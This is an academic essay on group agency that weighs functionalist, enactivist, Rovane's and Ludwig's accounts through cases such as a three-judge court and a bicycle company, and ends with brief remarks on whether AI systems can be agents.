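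List and Pettit (2008), in *Group agency and supervenience*, conclude that the supervenience of group judgments on members' judgments is "set-wise" and not "proposition-wise". Members' judgments on all the connected questions, taken together, can fix the group's judgment about liability, but their judgments about liability alone generally can't. List and Pettit take this holistic relation to show that group agency is not mysterious, since everything still depends on the members, although the group can hold a judgment that is not a direct continuation of theirs.

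The straw vote makes the relation looser still. When two courts with identical initial votes reach different verdicts, the difference must come from the discussion, such as who found which argument persuasive. One can still say that facts about the judges determine the verdict, but these facts must include how the judges respond to one another as well as their initial opinions.

In a draft of his paper on groups with minds, Pettit describes certain groups as minded in a way that is "starkly discontinuous" with the minds of their members. Such discontinuity isn't enough to show that the court has a mind of its own. A student could email the contract questions to three retired judges who have never met, count their answers in a spreadsheet, and get the result "liable". Two of the three would disagree with that result, but the three wouldn't have formed a new mind. Similarly, the average household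 may contain 2.4 people although no actual household does. Discontinuity isn't necessary either, because a court with a mind presumably wouldn't lose it whenever the judges agreed.

The contract case does refute the simplest deflationary view, on which a court's judgment is just what most of its judges think. A deflationist can retreat to the claim that "the court holds the defendant liable" is shorthand for "the judges' agreed procedure has produced the result that the defendant is liable". Whether this paraphrase leaves anything out depends on how the result is used. Nobody does anything with the student's spreadsheet, but after the court's verdict, Judges 1 and 2 help draw up an order for damages that they privately think is unjustified, and in a related case they treat the contract as valid. The court's finding now has the role that a belief must have on the functional account. The voting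 rule is part of the mechanism that gives it this role, roughly as the rule for adopting forecasts was part of what made the bicycle company expect lower sales.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes a related test of whether later courts give a court's stated premises as much weight when only a minority of its judges supported them as when a majority did.

Revision after a straw vote seems to be better evidence of a mind than any fixed rule, because it involves something like reasoning. A sceptic may reply that only the judges reason. Szigeti (2014), who argues against the idea that groups are epistemic agents, describes reasoning as monitoring and controlling one's own cognitive processes, and the judges are certainly the ones who notice that the votes conflict. But Judge 1's own opinions are consistent. He notices a contradiction in the court's record, and he may help to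 remove it by agreeing to a verdict he thinks is wrong. If this counts as monitoring one's own judgments, those judgments are the court's. The sceptic can still insist that Judge 1 is merely looking after a document, and I don't think the discursive dilemma alone can settle that.

### Rovane's stronger demand

Pettit wants a group's attitudes to be consistent because contradictory attitudes can't guide what it does. Rovane (1997), in *The Bounds of Agency*, asks for a commitment to achieving overall rational unity within a single point of view. A unified agent tries to take account of everything it believes and wants before it decides what to do. A court that reconciles its findings within each case but never compares one case with another would not be unified in this sense.

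Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, lists the norms Rovane has in mind. An agent should resolve conflicts among its beliefs, accept what its beliefs imply, and rank its preferences consistently, so that if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it also prefers tea to water. Rovane requires an agent to be committed to these norms, but not to meet them perfectly.

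This commitment also determines where one agent stops and another begins. John Locke distinguished a person from the human animal, but he explained a person's unity by the unity of consciousness. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane instead explains it by rational relations among thoughts, held together by a commitment to some unifying project. These relations need not match the boundaries of one human body, so Rovane concludes that several human beings could together make up one person, and that one human being could contain several persons.

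A woman might plan cigarette advertising during the week and run an anti-smoking campaign at weekends. If the conflict bothers her and she keeps trying to resolve it, she is one agent, though a poorly unified one. But she might never weigh the two projects against each other. Each might have its own plans, priorities and information, and she might decide what to do in each as if the other didn't exist. On Rovane's view, there may then be two agents in one human life, and contradictions between them would be no more irrational than a disagreement between two people.

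The same reasoning applies to groups. When Judge 1 drafts the order for damages, he reasons from the premise that the defendant is liable, which he doesn't believe. Rovane would say this thinking belongs to the court's point of view, although it takes place in Judge 1's head. His own point of view would then cover less than a whole human life.

In *Group Agency and Individualism*, Rovane (2014) objects to List and Pettit's attempt to accept group agents as real while treating human beings as the natural persons. She argues that rational unity always takes effort and will, even in a single human being. If people put that effort into a group, they may have less unity in their own lives.

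Rovane thinks group agency typically has this effect, but it seems less common than she thinks. Judge 1 can ask himself whether to resign over verdicts he disagrees with, and he would then weigh his work for the court against everything else he cares about. As long as he is prepared to ask that question, he seems to be one agent who has taken on a role. Rovane's conclusion better fits people who have stopped asking whether to give up their roles.

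Lewis-Martin raises a different problem, that commitment doesn't show who belongs to a group. Someone who urges her friends to vote for a party may be as committed to it as its treasurer is, but that doesn't make her part of it. Rovane could answer that she doesn't mean enthusiasm for a party's aims. The party uses the treasurer's figures in its deliberations, and he has to adjust them when they conflict with its plans, whereas nobody has to do anything when the supporter's opinions conflict with those plans. Some cases will still be doubtful, such as that of an outside adviser whom the party always consults.

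Lewis-Martin also objects that Rovane builds too much of human psychology into agency. Bees and ants probably form group agents, but a colony has no commitment to the norms of rationality. This is a good objection if Rovane's condition is meant to cover every agent, but it has less force if the condition is meant for agents that can reflect on their reasons and discuss them with others, which *Rationality and persons* identifies with persons. An ant colony needs enough coordination to avoid moving to two nests at once, but it doesn't need to care about being consistent.

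### How much inconsistency an agent can have

Kornhauser and Sager contrast groups with an idealised individual who has resolved every inconsistency in her views. They argue that her reasons and conclusions could fit together perfectly, while a group that votes on both may find this logically impossible. The comparison is a little unfair to groups, since no actual individual meets that ideal. The impossibility also arises only if the group must follow its members' votes on every question. A court that is willing to revise its votes can be as consistent as the idealised individual.

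An individual can also get into the judges' predicament. Suppose Anna believes whatever she thinks is more likely than not. If she is 60 per cent sure that there was a contract and 60 per cent sure that there was a breach, and the two are independent, she will believe each of them but disbelieve that there were both. If she raises her standard to 99 per cent, the same conflict can still arise, but it takes more propositions. The philosopher David Makinson described a similar case in 1965. An author believes every statement in her book, but also reasonably believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. Her beliefs are inconsistent, but nobody would conclude from this that she is not an agent.

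Deductive closure is also impossible for any human being if it covers everything a person believes. Someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. The theorem requires much less, since it applies only to the propositions a group is considering. Three judges can be expected to see what follows from a contract and a breach.

A plausible standard would therefore depend on where an inconsistency lies and what happens when it is discovered. The author's contradictory beliefs don't stop her from sending the book to the printer. But if a court orders the defendant to pay damages and also declares that he owes nothing, the bailiff can't carry out both decisions. An agent can have some conflicts of this kind and remain an agent, as people do when they promise to be in two places on the same evening. If such conflicts were frequent enough, though, no set of beliefs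 and goals would explain what the agent did.

Pettit objects that pure majority voting can lock a group into irrational attitudes and make it insensitive to the problems they cause. If someone points out to Anna that she has promised to be in two places at once, she will normally cancel one of the appointments. A court that settled every question by counting votes and could not reopen them would have to keep its contradiction, however many people pointed it out. Such a court might contradict itself less often than Anna does and still have a weaker claim to be a single agent.

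## The view that an agent must persist, maintain itself and have a body

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that maintaining oneself matters more for mind and agency than being consistent. They take the enactive approach, which explains minds by how living things keep themselves going by interacting with their surroundings. If a student collects three judges' opinions in a spreadsheet and adds a formula that removes every contradiction, the answers fit together better than most people's beliefs do. But nothing in the spreadsheet works to keep it going, so nothing goes wrong for it if the student closes the file and never opens it again.

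### Three conditions and a bacterium

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start from an ordinary idea: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They derive three conditions from it:

1. **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do so.
2. **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
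3. **Normativity:** the system regulates this interaction by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by them.

They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient. Their test cases show what happens when one is missing:

| | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
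| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tremor comes from a person's own body but serves no goal. Warmth is good for a kitten, but its mother provides it. A bacterium changes how its flagella rotate, which takes it towards the food it needs to stay alive.

The argument for individuality starts with things that lack it, such as a desk, a lamp and a pen that make up a "workplace" only because someone uses them together. If every agent needed an observer to pick it out like this, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some agents must mark themselves off, but not obviously that all of them must, since one self-defining observer could pick out any number of other things.

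Asymmetry is harder to define than it looks. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, take it to mean that an agent manipulates itself in its environment more than the environment manipulates it. But a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work, and someone diving off a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slipped. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for something weaker than being the main cause. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of its environment, and Q the conditions that govern how they interact:

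- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S) over some period T, where p is part of Q

The first two lines are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. In the third, the agent's own state temporarily changes some of the conditions. The diver's legs change the situation from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls the diver down. A company that can't influence the price of steel does something similar when it signs a fixed-price contract. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides which quantities count as conditions and which as ordinary variables.

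The normativity condition conflicts most sharply with the functional account. The condition requires that an agent's activity be able to succeed or fail, as a bacterium's search for food can and a planet's motion under gravity can't. Norms that a designer imposes don't count. Pettit's robot, which stands fallen bottles up again, would therefore not be an agent, because it makes no difference to the robot whether the bottles stay down.

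### Autonomy as self-maintenance

Barandiaran and colleagues think one kind of organisation can produce all three features. They call a network of processes autonomous if each process depends on at least one other, helps at least one other to continue, and would run down if cut off from the network. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, which keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. They define an agent as an autonomous system that also helps to sustain itself by adjusting how it interacts with its environment. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces this kind of agency from the first protocells to human beings.

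Lewis-Martin applies the idea to groups, using two terms from the enactive literature. A system has operational closure if its processes together produce and sustain those same processes. It is precarious if each process would stop without support from the others. A closed system can still depend on its environment. A plant's roots and leaves sustain each other, and sunlight sustains both, but the plant does nothing to sustain the sun, so the sun belongs to its environment. Precariousness matters because something like a crystal can persist without doing anything once it has formed.

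### A painting company and a reading group

John and Jane agree to paint their house together. If John injures his back, Jane can carry on painting. Her activity doesn't depend on his, so Lewis-Martin concludes that the pair are not a group agent. He thinks the answer may change if they start a painting company:

1. John finds customers and agrees prices, which gives Jane houses to paint.
2. Jane's painting brings in the money that keeps the business going, including John's part of it.
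3. If either of them stops and nobody takes over, the other's work soon stops too, and the company closes.
4. Either of them can be replaced by someone who does the same job.

The first two steps give the company operational closure, and the third makes it precarious. The fourth gives it what the philosopher Hans Jonas called "needful freedom". A company needs people but not any particular people, just as an organism needs matter but not any particular matter. The company's customers remain part of its environment, although it couldn't survive without them. If Jane did John's work herself instead of finding someone to replace him, Lewis-Martin thinks the group agent would disappear and leave one person running a business.

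Lewis-Martin counts reading groups, like groups of friends, as only people who share intentions. His test suggests why. Suppose six people meet each month to discuss a novel. If Ben leaves, Anna can still read the book and discuss it with the other four. If everyone loses interest, the meetings will end, but the members kept coming because of their own enthusiasm, which no process in the group produced or renewed. The result would be less clear if the group collected subscriptions, used them to rent a room and advertise, and recruited a new member whenever someone left. Lewis-Martin accepts that the line between the two kinds of group is thin.

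List and Pettit deny that rescuers who form a human chain are a group agent. Lewis-Martin says they are one, because the chain breaks if someone in the middle lets go, and he sees no reason why an agent should have to last longer than one rescue. But two people carrying a table that neither can lift alone depend on each other in the same way. If mutual dependence were enough, almost any job too hard for one person would create a new agent.

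Lewis-Martin can reply that closure only makes something an individual, and that an agent must also meet the other two conditions. But under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, an agent's norms arise from what it needs to continue, so it is doubtful that the chain has norms of its own. Its purpose is to save the swimmer, which matters to the rescuers whether or not the chain survives. The definition also has trouble with a foundation that sets out to give away all its money and close within ten years. The foundation has to keep itself going until then, but its survival doesn't explain its grants.

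### Commitment and collective acceptance

Lewis-Martin prefers his account to Rovane's, on which a commitment to rational unity fixes the boundaries of an agent. He suspects that she confuses a cause with a component. Human thinking is closely connected with human action, but that doesn't make thinking part of what agency is. A plant, for example, turns its leaves towards the light without having beliefs.

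Lewis-Martin also presents her with a dilemma. If she means that groups literally have beliefs and commitments, he thinks she is almost certainly wrong, because the beliefs people hold on a group's behalf are not the group's own. If she is speaking metaphorically, he thinks she should say what the metaphors stand for. A functionalist would reject the first part of this argument. The bicycle company's forecast plays the role of a belief even though employees wrote it, so Lewis-Martin needs another reason to deny that it is one.

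The philosopher Raimo Tuomela holds that group agents are partly fictitious. They have no brains, so in his view they can't really reason or intend anything, but they have real effects because people act as their members. On his account, John and Jane become a group agent when they jointly intend to paint the house, because they and others then take them to be a group. Members must accept the group's "ethos", its central aims and practices. The group accepts a claim if and only if its members collectively accept it for the group. Members are "position-holders", so if Jean joins and John leaves, the group continues as long as Jane and Jean uphold its ethos. The same people can also form a band and a book club, which would be two more group agents.

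Lewis-Martin objects that this requires too much knowledge and agreement. A worker who packs one component may not know what the finished product is for. Jonas called such workers "goal-blind", and they can serve a purpose without sharing it. Companies also rely increasingly on machines, such as self-service checkouts and software that places advertisements, and these can't accept an ethos.

Tuomela could answer that only the people who decide for the group need to accept its ethos, and that a checkout is equipment, like a delivery van. On Lewis-Martin's account, a process is part of a company if the two sustain each other, whether or not a person carries it out. That seems a better way to identify the parts of a company. Tuomela's account may still better explain why people regard themselves as members, and Lewis-Martin is willing to keep it as an account of how groups and their members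 interact.

### The same group after everyone has left

List and Pettit hold that a group agent must be able to survive changes in its membership. If a company's plans disappeared whenever one director resigned, the plans would seem to be that director's. Yet a partnership that would close if either partner left might pursue its own agreed policies for thirty years. Surviving a change of members therefore seems to be good evidence of group agency, but not a requirement for it.

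They add that a group must be identifiable over time by how its beliefs and desires evolve. Lewis-Martin replies that one can't trace how they evolve without first knowing which system they belong to. He follows the philosopher Anne Sophie Meincke in treating a persisting thing as a process that remains stable. Apple, for example, survived the death of Steve Jobs because he filled a role in a structure that continued without him. Remaining stable can also require change, since a company that never adapts to a new market may fail.

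A merger is a problem for both approaches. Suppose the bicycle company merges with a scooter maker of the same size. The new board keeps the first company's forecasts, adopts the second company's profit target and chooses a new name, so the beliefs and goals come from both companies. Two self-sustaining systems have become one, but the definition of autonomy doesn't settle whether either of the old ones still exists. The company register will show which companies legally exist, but that may depend on whether the lawyers arranged for one company to absorb the other or for a new one to replace both. They may have made that choice to save tax, which seems irrelevant to whether an agent survives.

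A new charter can change an organisation's purpose while leaving the organisation intact. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio, and turned to birth defects after vaccines had brought the disease under control. If a group's ethos fixes its identity, a new group arguably took over the old one's offices and volunteers. On the view that self-maintenance fixes identity, the same charity survived by adopting a new purpose. This view fits ordinary practice better, since nobody would expect the change of purpose to cancel the charity's debts. Tuomela could avoid the conclusion that a new group took over by describing the ethos more broadly, perhaps as protecting children's health, but then it is unclear how broad a description may be.

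These puzzles don't show that companies and charities are not agents. A bacterium can divide in two after twenty minutes, and neither half is more clearly the original, but the bacterium was still an agent while it swam towards food. An agent has to last long enough for its goals to guide what it does. An agent that makes promises has to last longer, so that it can keep them.

### Three ways of having a body

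Stapleton and Froese use the term "deep embodiment" for the idea that a body is essential to a mind, rather than a tool the mind uses. The best argument for requiring a living body is that living things have something at stake. A rock continues to exist without doing anything, but an organism dies if its metabolism stops, so food is good for it whatever anyone else thinks. It is harder to explain why bankruptcy is bad for a company than why it is bad for the company's staff.

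No group is a living organism in the ordinary biological sense, although its members may be. But the argument seems to support requiring self-maintenance rather than biological life. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that some groups can meet the three conditions without being alive, though she accepts that their living members are directly responsible for meeting asymmetry and normativity. A person is an agent even though their metabolism takes place in living cells, so the members' role does not show that only the members are agents, as a deflationist may conclude.

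**A physically connected body.** An ant colony can move to a new nest only if its ants walk there or carry one another. Stapleton and Froese say that the colony is integrated in its behaviour but not in its material. The same is true of companies and courts. The human chain is physically connected while the rescuers hold hands, which suggests that physical connection has little to do with whether a group is an agent. Physical connection is also not enough to make something an agent, since a rock moves as one piece when kicked.

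A better argument for physical connection concerns experience. Stapleton and Froese think that having a subjective point of view depends on a specialised system that monitors and regulates the body's internal state, which people feel as emotion. They doubt that individuals could sustain such a system without being physically integrated, so they doubt that groups are subjects, but they still allow that groups can be agents.

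*An Eye for an 'I'* (Miller, 2025) argues that agency requires embodiment because an agent must be able to sense and manipulate the world it inhabits. This is a good reason to require that an agent have some way of getting information and acting on it, but the agent's parts don't have to be physically joined for that. A company, for example, can learn from sales figures in one city and close a factory in another.

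Ant colonies do well by the standard that an agent must maintain its own boundary. Chemical markers distinguish members from strangers, specialised ants guard the entrances, and the colony keeps its temperature and food supply within limits. Stapleton and Froese think such colonies may be the clearest examples of collective agents. They contrast the colonies with simulated flocks, in which each bird avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' speed and stays close to them. A flock may move itself as a whole, but it stops existing if the birds stop following these rules. It fails the normativity condition because there is no intermediate state in which it is doing badly and can act to recover.

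A company maintains a boundary through contracts, passwords, and rules for hiring and dismissal. The systems theorist John Mingers objects that a self-producing system must make its own components, but groups don't make their members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had proposed that the components are communications, such as an order that leads to an invoice and then a payment. Mingers replied that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from the people involved. One could instead treat the components as activities that the company sustains, such as an employee's search for customers. A person could then take part in two companies while the companies remained separate systems.

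The main reason to require such a boundary is that otherwise the limits of an agent depend on who is describing it. But even the enactive conditions leave some choice about where the boundary lies. Fred Cummins pointed out that if the kitten and its mother count as one system, the movement that warms the kitten comes from inside the system, and the feline family seems to be an agent. Tomczyk concludes that an observer's interests help to determine where an agent's boundaries lie. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that one should look at how the processes depend on each other. The mother's milk supply depends on the kitten's suckling but her breathing doesn't, so this test limits the choice without removing it.

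The best argument against requiring a self-maintained boundary is that such a boundary seems irrelevant to many actions. A woman on a ventilator may depend on nurses and machines to stay alive, and still decide to leave her house to her niece. Her beliefs about her niece and what she wants for her explain that decision. An enactivist can point out that her cells continue to maintain themselves, but this doesn't explain why she made it. Self-maintenance may explain why things can go well or badly for an agent without being necessary for agency.

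If an agent needs a living body, no software can be an agent, however it behaves. If it needs a physically connected body, a program that controls a robot might qualify, while the same program running across several data centres would not. A requirement for a self-maintained boundary is easier for software to meet, but still demanding. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the three enactive conditions to language models, which are networks trained to predict text, and concludes that they fail individuality and normativity and partly fail asymmetry. After training, processing a prompt does not change the network itself, and people keep the computers running. A program that had to earn the money for its own servers, and changed what it did when the money ran low, would come closer to meeting these conditions. Tomczyk leaves open the possibility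 of such artificial agents, and Miller, whose standard is lower, thinks some existing models are agents of a limited kind.

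## The view that groups have no minds of their own

A company keeps going only because people hire staff, send invoices and pay the electricity bill. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues that these people and their minds are enough to explain everything a company does. On his view, it can be literally true that a company announced something or filed for bankruptcy, but the company doesn't need a mind of its own to do so.

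### What sentences about groups mean

"Anna and Ben carried a table upstairs" has two readings. Ludwig explains the difference by the order of "each" and "there is":

- **Separately:** for each of them, there is an event of a table going upstairs that this person alone brought about.
- **Together:** there is one event of a table going upstairs that each of them, and nobody else, helped to bring about.

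Both readings involve only two agents and one or two events. If Anna and Ben carried the table together on purpose, each also intended that they do so under a shared plan, but these intentions too belong to Anna and Ben.

This is harder to apply to "The bicycle company raised its prices". A welder on the night shift had no part in raising the prices and may not know that they went up. Ludwig therefore needs to explain how an act by a few people can count as an act by the company.

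### A company announces a price rise

In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) starts from how people use representatives in private life. Someone with a power of attorney can complete the sale of a house for its owner, and the owner has then sold the house. Ludwig explains how representatives act for groups by appealing to roles that people accept. A piece of wood is the king in a game of chess only because both players treat it as the king, and a banknote is money for a similar reason. Ludwig, like Searle, says that such things have a status function, which they can perform only because the people dealing with one another accept that they have it. A status role is a status function that a person performs by making their own choices, as a judge or a press officer does.

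Suppose the bicycle company announces that its prices will rise:

1. The people who join the company accept its structure, including the board's power to delegate.
2. The board authorises a pricing committee to set prices.
3. The committee decides that bicycles will cost six per cent more from 1 March, and gives the press officer, Maria, a statement to read.
4. Maria reads it to bicycle dealers at a trade fair. They know what her job is and recognise that she is doing it.
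5. The company has now announced the rise, and has committed itself to the dealers to charge the new prices.

The committee members intend the price rise, Maria intends to read the statement, and the dealers come to expect higher prices. Nothing else has to intend or expect anything. Maria may privately think six per cent is far too much. If she mentions the new prices to a friend at dinner, the company hasn't announced them, because she isn't speaking as its press officer. The company also hasn't announced them if a stranger climbs onto the stage and reads out the same words.

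Ludwig concludes that "announce" has a different significance when applied to groups. When Maria announces her engagement, she performs the speech act herself. A company's announcement consists of an authorised person's speech act and an arrangement, accepted on both sides, that this act will commit the company.

On this analysis, the company didn't intentionally choose six per cent. Ludwig compares the case to a club that leaves hiring to its president. If the president hires John Smith, the club has hired him, but its members intended only to hire staff. Likewise, if an investor lets an agent manage her money, she intentionally has it managed but doesn't intentionally buy each share.

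Ludwig points out that people can help to bring something about without causing it in the usual way. Each person in a ring around a house, for example, helps to surround it simply by being part of the ring. Similarly, the welder helps give the committee its authority by accepting the company's structure. He may have accepted it as people accept a contract without reading the fine print. The same account applies to people who join long after the committee was set up.

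This makes the welder's contribution very slight. Ludwig's second answer seems better. It allows that some members may contribute nothing to what the company does, and requires only a network of roles in which some people represent the others. This gives up the idea that every member is an agent of everything the company does, but it doesn't add another mind.

Maria might also misread the statement and say "sixteen per cent". Ludwig holds that only an authorised message counts as the group's announcement. Yet many legal systems would bind a company to what its representative said if the other side reasonably relied on it. Ludwig could treat this as one more rule that companies and their customers accept. The functional account has more trouble with this case, because the company would be committed to charging sixteen per cent more although nothing inside it plays the role of an intention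 to do so.

### Beliefs without a believer

In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Ludwig applies his analysis to the organisations that seem least dependent on particular people. He can explain the survival of a corporation's roles by people's continued acceptance of them. Similarly, chess players who lose a king can use a bottle cap instead, because they still accept the role it fills. So if a corporation keeps the same policies through successive waves of staff, that need not mean the policies belong to something other than the staff.

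It is less clear what he should say about belief. Maria can make an announcement for the company, but nobody can believe on its behalf that bicycle sales will fall. A sceptic could say that "the company expects sales to fall" is shorthand for a rule about what its employees should assume at work. The purchasing manager may think the forecast is nonsense, but she still orders tyres as though it were correct.

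The case of the three judges does not refute this version of scepticism, because the sceptic can treat the court's verdict as a result the judges have agreed to act on, whatever most of them believe.

### Rupert and the flour beetles

Robert Rupert treats group minds as a question for cognitive science. Members of a natural kind, such as copper or mammals, share so many properties that one can learn about some by studying others. If individual minds and groups belonged to one cognitive kind, psychologists' discoveries about people should often apply to groups. Rupert thinks existing models don't support this, because although some fit both individuals and groups, the similarities they capture are too slight to make the two a single kind.

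Models of choice show what he has in mind. When a person chooses between two options, some psychologists represent the evidence for each option by a quantity that grows until it reaches a threshold. Leaving out random noise, the equation for the first option is:

dx₁/dt = I₁ − k·x₁ − w·x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the accumulated support for the two options, I₁ is the incoming evidence for the first, k is the rate at which support leaks away, and w is how strongly the options suppress each other. A matching equation governs x₂. In a brain, x₁ might be the activity of a population of neurons. In a honeybee swarm looking for a new nest, it might be the number of scouts that favour one site. Scouts suppress support for a rival site by butting the bees that are dancing to advertise it.

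The resemblance is striking, but ecologists use similar equations for two species of beetle that compete for the same flour, and nobody concludes that the beetles are making a decision. A model can therefore fit both brains and swarms merely because both contain things that grow and compete, as do many systems that have nothing to do with cognition.

Rupert wants the likeness to extend to the finer details that psychologists find in people. In 2004 he used this standard to argue against the claim that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory. People who have learned to pair "dog" with "lamp" find it harder to learn to pair "dog" with "river". A notebook doesn't show this effect, because its owner can cross out one word and write another. The bicycle company's supplier database doesn't show it either, because an employee can enter a new telephone number as easily as the old one.

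Some effects in groups resemble effects in individuals. If three people recall a list of words together, they usually produce fewer words than if each recalls the list alone and someone combines their answers, an effect psychologists call collaborative inhibition. Similarly, a person who is shown some of the words on a list tends to recall fewer of the rest. But the main explanation of the group effect is that hearing other people's answers disrupts the order in which each person searches their own memory. The group recalls less because its members do, so the experiment gives little reason to think the group has a memory of its own.

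Rupert's argument would be much weaker if groups showed many such effects and the members' psychology didn't explain them. For example, researchers might find that companies that had learned one way of building a part took longer to learn another, following the same detailed pattern as people learning pairs of words. If the pattern persisted even when all the staff had been replaced between the first method and the second, the employees' memories could hardly explain it.

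Research on honeybees provides a much more specific match than the one with the flour beetles. In 2018 Andreagiovanni Reina and colleagues analysed a model of how a colony chooses a nest. The modelled colony took longer to decide when there were more sites, decided faster when the sites were better, and made errors that depended on both the average quality of the sites and the difference between them. All three relationships correspond to laws that psychologists had found in individual people and animals. However, this was a mathematical analysis rather than a measurement of live swarms, and three laws of choice are a small part of psychology.

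A defender of the functional account can object that agents needn't form a psychological kind. A sundial and a quartz watch both tell the time, although knowing how to repair one doesn't help with repairing the other. List claims only that a company can meet his three conditions for agency. Rupert's evidence doesn't count against that claim, but it does count against using it to predict that a company will remember, forget or learn as people do.

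### Whether a group agent has to be rational

List and Pettit's case for group minds also depends on an assumption about rationality. The economist Sugden (2012), in *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, reviewed their book *Group Agency*, in which he notes that the aggregation of judgements plays a central role. One can set out the argument that takes them from aggregation to group minds as follows:

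- **Premise 1:** A group agent's attitudes must be rational.
- **Premise 2:** A group can't guarantee this if it follows its members' views on every question.
- **Conclusion:** A group agent must be able to depart from its members' views, and to that extent has a mind of its own.

The impossibility theorem supports the second premise, while the question in Sugden's title concerns the first. If group agents don't have to be rational, the theorem is still true, but it no longer shows that a group agent must have attitudes that differ from its members'. Rejecting the first premise wouldn't show that groups aren't agents, and it might make it easier for them to qualify, since an inconsistent committee could then be an agent.

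The premise is doubtful if it requires full consistency. Suppose the bicycle company has two rules: every bicycle must sell for at least thirty per cent more than it costs to make, and no bicycle may sell for more than the cheapest rival's. The rules conflict whenever steel is expensive. A manager might follow whichever rule she remembers each time, and the company might still earn its eight per cent for decades. Simple rules can work well in a company's own market even if nobody has made them consistent.

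List and Pettit could use a weaker premise, that a group agent must resolve the conflicts that would stop it from acting. But this would support a weaker conclusion, because how often a company has to override its members would then depend on how often its conflicting judgments bear on the same decision. One would have to study companies to find out how often that happens.

### Three kinds of fiction

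In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) distinguishes three ways of denying that group agents are real. He rejects all three and defends what he calls a strong realist position. His account of how groups form and act on attitudes suggests a reply to each denial.

Some people think that group agents are **expressive fictions**, because crediting a group with agency is only a metaphor, like a sailor calling the sea angry. Pettit can reply that a company literally meets his definition of an agent, since it pursues its purposes flexibly as circumstances change. The bicycle company may cancel its price rise if steel becomes cheaper, whereas the sea has no purposes to pursue. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that all talk of companies' actions is figurative, but it doesn't answer Ludwig, who thinks the company literally announced the price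 rise and denies only that a group mind was involved.

A **pragmatic fiction** is a convenient way of talking about agency that belongs primarily to some distinct individual or set of individuals. If a founder makes every decision for her company, people may say that the company wants to expand, but the wish is hers. Pettit can accept this about some companies, but for other groups he relies on cases like that of the three judges. When the court finds the defendant liable based on its votes about the contract and the breach, no majority of the judges agrees with all its findings. Only Judge 3 does, and the court isn't simply following him, since the other two could have outvoted him on either question.

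Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, challenges this defence by looking more closely at how individuals interact within groups. He thinks that group agency can be a useful fiction, but that the real agents are the individuals. One reason to take this view seriously is that the judges' case assumes honest voting. Judge 1 believes that there was a contract but no breach. He can see that a vote on the premises will make the defendant liable, so he might vote that there was no contract. Judge 2 honestly votes the same way, and the defendant wins. Both judges wanted this result, and Judge 1's wish to bring it about can explain it.

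But the vote hasn't brought the court's findings into line with the judges' beliefs, because the court now holds that there was no contract and only Judge 2 believes that. Pettit could point out that the finding will still guide later cases, even if it began as a tactical vote. A sceptic will answer that later judges follow it because they accept a rule about precedent. Judge 1's tactics explain why the court made its finding, but they don't determine whether the finding is a belief of the court.

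The third accusation is that group agents are **theoretical fictions**, because a theory of the social world can do without them. Pettit's side can use List's argument that we have to treat some groups as agents to explain what they do. The sceptic's best reply is to explain what these groups do by the roles within them, without a group mind. For example, dealers can predict that the bicycle company will raise its prices whoever sits on the pricing committee, because anyone on it will have the same figures and instructions.

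The two sides disagree less here than the word "fiction" suggests. A review of *Group Agency* says the book is philosophically interesting mainly for the tension between two of List and Pettit's claims. They hold that group agents are real and irreducible, but also that explanations of the social world must essentially be about individuals and their properties. If a sceptic explains the price rise by people's roles, List and Pettit can accept the whole explanation. They will add that people organised in this way make up an agent, and the sceptic will ask what more that explains.

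### What a complete record would settle

Suppose two historians, one who follows Ludwig and one who follows List, have a complete record of the bicycle company, including every email, meeting and private thought of its employees. Both could learn from it whether the committee's figures led to the price rise or whether the chairman had already promised it to a friend. If the staff ignored the official forecast, both could agree that the company never really expected sales to fall.

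Records could also settle much of the disagreement between Moen and Pettit in a particular case. A court's records would show whether its judges voted honestly, and whether their tactics explained its verdicts better than its stated reasons did. Testing Rupert's doubts would require experiments, because one company's history may not show whether companies in general learn and forget as people do.

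But suppose the forecast did guide the staff for years, even though several of them didn't believe it. The follower of List would call the forecast a belief of the company, and the follower of Ludwig would call it a rule that the employees accepted. Neither expects another document to prove the other wrong. They disagree about whether having a state that functions as a belief is enough for believing a claim, or whether a believer must also be able to understand the claim. If understanding is necessary, the sceptic has a strong case, since the people in the company seem to do all the understanding.

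### Systems with no members

Ludwig's explanation works because a company is made up of people who already have intentions, whereas a single AI system has no such members. When a chess program sacrifices its queen, no part of the program wanted to do so. The programmers may not have foreseen the move, and they may be too weak at chess to see why it works. One can trace the program's general purpose to the people who built it, but the choice of this particular move is hard to attribute to any of them.

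A sceptic about AI therefore has to argue that nothing has the program's apparent beliefs and goals, rather than that they belong to somebody else. The arithmetic inside the program isn't enough to show this, because the same reasoning would apply to a human brain, whose individual neurons don't want to win at chess either. The sceptic needs some other difference between brains and programs, and Ludwig's account of roles doesn't provide one. That account would apply more directly to a group of AI agents, but only if each agent already had intentions of its own.

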